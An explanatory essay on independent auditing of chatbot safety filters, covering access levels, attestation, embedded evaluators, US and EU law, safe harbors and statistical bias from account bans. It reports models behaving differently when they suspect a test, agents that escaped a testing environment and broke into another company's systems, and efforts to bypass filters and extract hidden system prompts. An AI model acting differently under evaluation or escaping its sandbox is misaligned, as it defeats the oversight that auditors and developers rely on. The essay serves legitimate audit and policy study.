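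These cases give auditors good reason to check for manipulation. But none of them involved a chatbot's safety filter, and they aren't evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has manipulated an audit.

### Models that suspect a test

A language model may also behave differently because it infers from a prompt that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, lists this as one of three main limitations of testing a finished model from outside in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

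Evaluation awareness can distort an audit even if the company is completely honest. It also defeats several remedies for manipulation. A covert account doesn't help if the model responds differently because the prompt is worded like a test, and a second account that sends the same prompt will probably get the same distorted answer. The two answers would match, but both would misrepresent what users get.

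An auditor could check whether a model responds differently to tests by sending it two versions of the same request, one written like an exam question and the other like a message from a real person. The comparison needs care, because a realistic message usually includes a reason for asking, and that reason may justify a different response. Access to the model's private reasoning would give more direct evidence, though the style of a test can presumably change the model's response without the reasoning mentioning a test.

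A guard model that only classifies text is less likely to reason about whether it is being tested. But it may still treat test-like wording differently, especially if its training data included many test prompts.

### Whether black-box access is enough

The best-known papers on this question are compatible, although they seem to disagree. Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, but add that it isn't always enough. Casper and colleagues argue that it is insufficient for rigorous audits.

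Cen and Alur make a good case for testing the finished system. Two companies could use the same data and training method and still produce models that behave differently, so documents alone can't establish how a product treats people. Black-box tests are also cheap, work on any design, and expose few trade secrets.

But they go too far when they call the results of black-box audits of AI "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. They contrast AI with human recruiters, who could lie to an auditor about whom they would hire. A company can deceive an auditor in the same way with software that recognizes the auditor and changes the system's responses. Casper and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting that developers who know the tests can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaws.

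Casper and colleagues also argue more convincingly for deeper access when the claim is that a failure never happens. A limited number of queries can't prove this, but examining the model's internals can provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a chatbot treats conservatives and liberals differently. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activations which political label a user had claimed, this would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than a set of matched pairs of prompts. Access to the internals also allows more efficient searches for inputs that defeat a safeguard.

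More recent experiments suggest that the right level of access depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. When these networks estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network helped much more than access to the classifier's internals. This makes sense because the gap is a difference in outputs. An auditor who wants to compare block rates should therefore ask for more test accounts before the model's weights.

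The result was very different when auditors had to detect manipulation. In this test, a dishonest developer reported the classifier's answer to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. Auditors who saw only the decisions did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50, whether they had one query per classifier or 1,400. On average, access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, access to the internal layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input by 0.05.

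Those gains bring the average AUC to only about 0.69, so an auditor relying on this method would still make many mistakes. The 1,500 classifiers were also far smaller than a chatbot. None of the auditors had a second source, which would probably help more than seeing the layers.

### What further access would settle

Different kinds of access would settle different claims about a filter.

| Access | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
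|---|---|---|
| Scores | Where the threshold lies and how close each request came to it | Whether other accounts have the same threshold |
| Logs of real use | The share of real requests blocked, and when that share changed | Whether each block was correct, until people review a sample |
| A version with the filters off | Which blocks come from separate filters and which from the model's training | What each filter does |
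| Staff-like access | The written rules, known errors and reasons for decisions | Anything outside the agreed scope or missing from the company's records |

With access to a version without filters, an auditor could measure the combined effect of all the filters. Suppose a chatbot refuses 32 percent of a set of prompts normally and 20 percent with its filters off. The model alone would answer 80 percent of the prompts, but users get answers to only 68 percent, so the filters stop 12 of every 80 requests the model would have answered, or 15 percent. To divide that figure between the input and output filters, the auditor would need to switch them off one at a time or see which one caused each block.

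The biggest gap in outside audits is information about real requests. Logs would fill that gap, as long as the company did not choose which logs to share.

Staff-like access gives the best evidence about intent. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook's ranking algorithm once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Outside tests might have shown that such posts spread widely, but not what Facebook's staff knew about them.

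Access to the internals might also help with soft refusals. A chatbot that says it doesn't know something may lack the information, or it may be withholding an answer it has classified as dangerous. Goyal and colleagues tested whether networks trained to detect lies could recognize this and other kinds of false denial. With full access, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. An auditor who saw only the first figure could easily trust such a detector too much.

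A company can hide some manipulation even from auditors who have its code and training data. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes between editing a model's parameters by hand and training many models but disclosing only the most flattering one. Code and data would reveal the editing but not the selection, because anyone who repeated the training would get the chosen model again. A company could similarly train 50 guard models and release the one that happened to do best on a well-known benchmark. If it had registered its selection plan in advance, an auditor could check whether it had followed the plan.

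### Proving which system answered

Some researchers want companies to provide attestation, a technical proof of what they are running that doesn't require handing over the model. The simplest check is to rerun the model and compare the answers, but that requires the weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a form of verifiable computation that would keep the model confidential and still let an auditor detect when a provider has not run it as stated, such as by using a cheaper one.

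Other proposals use secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. According to Godinot and colleagues' review of this work, cryptographic proofs usually need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of computing power, while secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer.

For filters, a proof would have to cover the guard models, thresholds, system prompt and account rules as well as the main model. Otherwise, a company could truthfully prove that it had run the right model and still use a special filter for the auditor. A proof that covered all of these would also give auditors the stable reference they now lack, but it would not show that the filter worked well.

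### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, AI companies began to let some outside evaluators work on their premises. In an early case that August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents. The agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

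Anthropic then pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goyal and colleagues also cite a September announcement by Anthropic about an embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot does not fulfill Altman's pledge.

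The terms differ between evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo's access is limited to an agreed scope, but it may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This matters because readers can't interpret a report that finds no problems without knowing what the evaluators couldn't examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.

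Neither project examines how often ChatGPT blocks harmless requests or whether it treats similar requests alike. OpenAI lists safeguards and monitoring among the program's subjects, so another evaluator may examine the filters. But these pilots are unlikely to settle complaints about over-blocking.

The company knows who its embedded evaluators are and can prepare for them, while outside auditors can hide their identity but can't see the company's records. After a covert audit ended, the outside auditors could give an embedded evaluator a list of the accounts they had used. The evaluator could then check the logs to see whether those accounts had received the same filter versions, thresholds and model routing as a random sample of similar accounts. The public report would need to contain little more than a yes or no, so the company could keep its thresholds secret, although it would have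 to give the evaluator access to the logs.

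## Law, contracts and account bans

A covert auditor usually has to break the company's rules. The auditor may register a test account with a false name or age, use a script to collect answers faster than the company permits, or send many requests that its policies forbid. In the United States, several kinds of law can apply, and the company can also close the account.

| Barrier | Whom it binds | What the auditor risks |
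|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Anyone who accepts them, usually by opening an account | A lawsuit for breach of contract |
| Account suspension | Anyone who needs the account | The end of the test |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Anyone who enters a computer system without authorization | Prosecution or a lawsuit |
| Section 1201 of US copyright law | Anyone who bypasses a technical lock on a copyrighted work | A lawsuit, or prosecution if done for profit |
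| Laws on child abuse images | Everyone, including AI companies | Prosecution |

Suspension is the most immediate of these risks. Twitch, TikTok and one of the chatbot companies in the GAO's tests suspended auditors' accounts, which they could do without a court's approval.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

The Hacking Policy Council, a coalition that campaigns for legal protection of security research, told the US Copyright Office in 2024 that AI companies' usual terms may forbid users to bypass safety mechanisms and may limit how many prompts they send. Companies can enforce these terms by suspending accounts and banning email addresses, network addresses and credit cards. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 also prohibited extracting output automatically, which would rule out a script that collects answers from the ChatGPT website.

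The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) examines two cases in which account suspensions affected research. *Masterkey*, a study of attacks on chatbots, left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts and partly because Ernie was designed mainly for Chinese. The study included only a small test of Ernie, but reported no such trouble testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots. A company that suspends testers quickly may therefore have fewer documented failures than its competitors, even if its filters are no better.

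In the other case, Midjourney banned an author named Southen after he reported that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, along with the subscription fees. The Copyright Office pointed out that he finished the project. But a researcher at a university with a strict ethics board, or one whose other work depended on the same account, might have stopped at the first ban.

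Boucher, an online safety researcher, also reports being banned by a service for this kind of testing. These few cases can't show how often companies suspend auditors. Researchers who abandon a project after a ban may never write about it, and companies may have suspended some accounts without realizing they belonged to researchers.

### When breaking the terms is a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Researchers long feared that prosecutors could treat any breach of a website's terms as a violation of this law. Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper described the five audit designs, and others sued the US government over the law. Some of them wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake employers and job seekers.

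In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington decided that violating a site's terms in this way would not be a crime under the act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. The ruling favored auditors, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. The Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so someone who may enter part of a system does not commit this crime by entering it for a bad purpose.

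An auditor who sends a forbidden question from a valid account is in a similar position, because the chatbot accepts questions from that account and the auditor gets no further into the company's computers than any other customer. But in a footnote the Court left open whether contracts can count as gates or only technical barriers can. The ruling therefore makes prosecution for breaking a chatbot's terms much less likely, but still possible.

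A ban weakens the auditor's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had accessed Facebook without authorization by continuing after Facebook ordered it to stop in a letter. *Van Buren* did not overrule that decision, so a cautious university lawyer could reasonably tell a researcher not to open a second account after a suspension, even if the first was lawful.

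The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that a federal charging policy protects security researchers from prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that protection for other AI research is less clear. Someone who tests whether a chatbot blocks more questions about one religion than another is looking for discrimination, which isn't necessarily a security flaw. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue a researcher.

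### Two platforms and their critics

Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which collected political ads from Facebook users who volunteered to install a browser extension. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that they stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. This also cut off their access to Facebook's own research tools, including the ad data that Laura Edelson, one of the project's leaders, had used in the audit of Facebook's political ad enforcement.

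Facebook justified closing the researchers' accounts partly by citing its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied publicly that the settlement did not require the closures and allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The reply undermined Facebook's explanation, but neither it nor the consent of the researchers' volunteers obliged Facebook to reopen the accounts.

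In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that later tested ten chatbots with scenarios of violence. X accused the group of scraping posts in breach of its terms of service and of improperly obtaining data through another company's login. It sought damages for advertising it had lost after the group's reports on hate speech. In March 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the case, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed the decision.

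The dismissal makes it harder for a company embarrassed by an audit to recover the resulting losses through a contract claim. But the judge did not hold that auditors may ignore terms of service. A company that sued for the cost of the scraping itself, or for an order to stop it, would have a more ordinary claim. Even a failed lawsuit can take up a lot of a small organization's money and time.

### The ban on bypassing digital locks

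Section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998 to protect works such as encrypted films. Software is also copyrighted, so some AI researchers worried that bypassing a chatbot's filter could violate it.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council and others asked to extend it to research on other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner stressed the value of such research in letters.

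The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) reports that the Register recommended against the exemption and that the Librarian accepted all her recommendations. The Register agreed that the research was valuable and likely noninfringing. But she concluded that the obstacles came from companies' control of their own services, not from section 1201, and that the conduct described probably didn't violate the section.

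Her argument depends on two definitions in the statute. A measure controls access if its ordinary operation requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. Circumventing the measure means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without that authority. The U.S. Copyright Office applied these definitions to three things that researchers had described as locks.

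A login system controls access by requiring a password or other credential, so breaking into one could violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. But a banned researcher who opens a new account enters a valid password, and most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. The Copyright Office said that it was not approving the practice.

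A limit on the number of requests is different, because people can satisfy it by waiting, without supplying any information. A researcher who slows a script down to stay under the limit is complying with it, and OpenAI's documentation explained how to do this. The Office had little evidence about researchers who spread requests over several network addresses, and was more tentative about them.

Safety filters and trained refusals were the most important category for auditors. The Office found that these do not control access to a work in the sense the law requires, since an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through without any key. It also doubted that a prompt written to get past a filter circumvents anything, because the system processes it like any other prompt. The company may still punish the user for such a prompt under its terms of service.

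This reading of the statute is sensible because a filter that evaluates each request on its content is more like a refusal to answer some questions than a barrier to accessing the whole system. It would also be strange if rewording a question could break federal copyright law.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which must advise the Register, agreed about new accounts and the limits on requests but disagreed about one use of prompts. It thought that using a prompt to extract a system prompt that the model had been trained not to reveal would be circumvention. An auditor who records which questions ChatGPT blocks therefore faces less legal risk than one who tries to recover its hidden instructions. Recovering those instructions could reveal more about a filter's structure, so some legal doubt remains about studying the part of the system on which outsiders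 have the least evidence.

The two agencies also disagreed about whether section 1201 deterred anyone. The NTIA gave weight to researchers' statements that it did. It argued that breaking a contract may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201, so the statute could still deter a researcher who was willing to risk the contract claim. The Register wanted concrete examples of research abandoned because of section 1201 and found none.

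Abandoned research is hard to document, and the successful studies the Register cited came from people who were not deterred. But the petitioners could have asked researchers which projects they had dropped, and why. In their best examples, Ernie and Midjourney, the obstacle appeared to be account suspensions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which the petitioners cited, acknowledges that legal protection would not prevent suspensions. On the evidence she had, the Register was probably right that suspensions were the main deterrent.

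Granting the exemption might even have done some harm by implying, as the Register noted, that similar research outside its limits was illegal, when it probably wasn't. She also had reservations about authorizing people to use companies' servers without permission, since answering large numbers of prompts costs money and could affect free services.

Supporters had mixed feelings about the outcome. HackerOne, a company that connects organizations with outside security testers, called its commentary *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the Office's reading because a researcher threatened under section 1201 could cite it in reply. But that reading isn't an exemption, and a court could interpret the statute differently.

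An existing exemption covers good-faith security research if the researcher uses a lawfully acquired device or has the authorization of the system's owner. A chatbot runs on the company's servers, so an auditor acting without permission usually meets neither condition. The NTIA suggested interpreting the exemption to cover some research on bias and other flaws, but the Register declined.

### The 2026 round

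The Copyright Office opened the next round on June 9, 2026, and took petitions until August 24. It has sorted proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). One class is an existing exemption for repairing medical devices, whose renewal met serious opposition. The overview also names a class on software repair but does not list all ten, so it doesn't show whether anyone has again proposed an exemption for AI research.

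The security exemption seems likely to be renewed. Blaze and Bellovin asked for this in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical devices. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to submit their legal arguments and evidence. Opponents can respond until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) does not allow new evidence in replies, so an example of a deterred researcher first raised at that stage would not count.

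Any proposal on AI research would need to answer the 2024 decision. The most useful evidence would be a company's threat to sue an auditor under section 1201, or records of a project that its lawyers stopped because of that risk. More examples of closed accounts would only support the Register's view that the problem lies outside section 1201. Even if a proposal succeeded, companies could still suspend accounts and sue for breach of contract.

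### Tests that could produce illegal images

The legal risk is most serious when an audit tests whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children. If the filter fails, the auditor has found something the public needs to know, but may also have produced and possessed illegal material.

US federal law punishes producing or possessing child sexual abuse images, and it also punishes attempts, so an auditor could face legal risk even when the filter blocks a request. A person who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them has a narrow defense to a possession charge. That could help someone who came across an image by accident, but not an auditor who planned hundreds of prompts to estimate a failure rate. The legal status of wholly synthetic images is more complicated, and few researchers would risk prosecution to test it.

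These laws apply to AI companies too, so the usual solution of asking the company to run the test itself doesn't work. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this ability. Limiting permission to approved bodies is reasonable for material this harmful, but it would still leave journalists and most academics unable to check the results.

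Auditors without authorization can study related safeguards, such as whether a chatbot gives good advice to a child who reports abuse. They can also ask a company for the results of authorized tests, including the number of prompts and failures. Neither approach gives an independent failure rate for image generation. Auditors should not estimate that rate from tests of other sexual content, because a company may use entirely different filters for that content.

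### A right to data in Europe

European law instead makes the largest platforms give researchers data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding, data security and research plan. The project must help people understand certain risks to society in the EU or the measures against them. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

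This procedure began operating in October 2025. It could in principle supply a sample of real requests with a record of which ones the system blocked, the data that outside audits of filters lack most. A separate part of Article 40 covers data that is already public, such as posts on a social network. That part helps much less with chatbots, because most conversations with them are private.

A chatbot also has to fall within the law. Chatbots built into a designated platform have the clearest connection to it. X is designated, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the act into its use of Grok. A stand-alone chatbot is harder to classify, because it does not publish users' posts and is not simply a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation.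 But the Commission still has to designate the service, and most of the obligations begin four months after it does.

If a designation covered only ChatGPT's search feature, OpenAI could argue that researchers had no right to data about blocked questions that involved no search. An auditor studying over-blocking of medical questions might then get a sample skewed toward recent news and other subjects that people look up.

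The European Commission has enforced researchers' rights against a platform's own terms. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting that data independently. In the US cases, by contrast, the courts only limited what a company could do to its critics and did not give the critics any data.

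### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans. In a 2024 paper, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for testing and disclosing flaws. They also asked companies not to suspend these researchers through ordinary enforcement, or at least to give them a fair way to appeal.

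Protection from suspension is more valuable than protection from lawsuits, for the reason the Copyright Office gave, but it is also harder to provide. A company can wait until users identify themselves before promising not to sue them, but automatic enforcement may close an account within minutes, before anyone at the company knows why the user was asking about explosives.

HackerOne's framework for good-faith AI research, published in January 2026, provides standard wording for companies to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat such research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that conflict with it. This goes beyond many existing disclosure policies, which usually exclude flaws that aren't about security, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. But the framework is voluntary and covers only the adopting company's own systems,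 so an auditor who compares chatbots from four companies is protected only if all four have adopted it.

The companies mainly worry that a safe harbor would also shelter people who intend harm. Someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon could claim to be an auditor, and the company can't easily tell from the prompts whether that is true. This is a serious objection to any rule that protects everyone who claims to be doing research.

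That objection is much weaker against a rule based on what the person does. A safe harbor could require a written plan, a limit on the number of prompts, secure storage of dangerous answers and quick disclosure to the company. It could exclude anyone who uses or publishes the dangerous details. The rules could also vary by subject. Measuring how often a chatbot declines to write jokes about different religions creates so little danger that a company has hardly any reason to ask for credentials, but it might fairly demand them for tests involving biological weapons.

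Registering auditors in advance would make it easy for a company to manipulate an audit, because it would know which accounts to treat differently. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies could let independent institutions, such as universities, decide which researchers to protect. Such an institution could also hold the list of test accounts and confirm an auditor's status only after the company suspends one of the accounts. The company would then learn about one account at a time, and the rest of the audit could remain covert.

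This would still interrupt the test, and the auditor would have to discard later results from any account the company had identified. It would work better than advance registration for checking whether ordinary users get the same treatment. Advance registration may be acceptable for testing whether a filter can stop a dangerous request at all, because a failure still counts when a registered auditor finds it.

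### How the limits distort the results

Account suspensions shrink an audit's sample, which matters most when the audit finds no failures. An auditor who sends 300 independent forbidden requests and sees every one blocked can rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, but if the company closes the account after 20 requests, the auditor can rule out only rates above 14 percent.

Suspensions can also distort a block rate. Suppose a chatbot blocks 20 percent of a set of prompts, and the company suspends each account at its third block. An account will last for 15 prompts on average, but some will get three blocks almost at once and show a very high block rate, while others will last much longer. If the auditor calculates a block rate for each account and averages them, the expected result is about 26 percent, with the excess due entirely to suspending accounts at the third block.

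The auditor can largely correct this by adding up all the blocks and dividing by all the prompts, provided there are many accounts. Another method is to leave out the last prompt from each account, which is always a block. The remaining rate for an account is

2 / (number of prompts − 1)

and its average is exactly 20 percent. Both corrections assume that the auditor sent the prompts in random order. If every account started with the mildest prompts and lost access before the most serious ones, the results would describe mainly the mild ones.

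Legal risk affects which topics researchers study as well as how many prompts they use. Cautious universities will more easily approve a study of over-blocking, which needs only permitted requests, than a test of how often dangerous requests get through. Published evidence may therefore cover over-blocking more fully than it covers how well filters protect people, and counting papers could mislead a reader about which problem is larger.

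Auditors also have good reason to prefer APIs, which companies design for automated use. Lipphardt and colleagues' study of languages and countries, which did not use chatbot websites, included more than 700,000 replies. Their comparison of websites with APIs included only 200 replies from websites. Labor and cost may explain much of that difference, but restrictions on automated use of consumer sites also discourage large samples. If a website blocks 20 of 100 unrelated prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point if it blocks the same share of 10,000.

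A larger API sample does not make up for a small website sample, because the two interfaces may have different filters. An auditor with limited access to the website should use it to test a random selection of the prompts already tested through the API. Even 100 prompts tested on both interfaces could reveal a large difference between them, and the auditor could enter these on the website by hand at an ordinary user's pace, which is less likely to get the account suspended.
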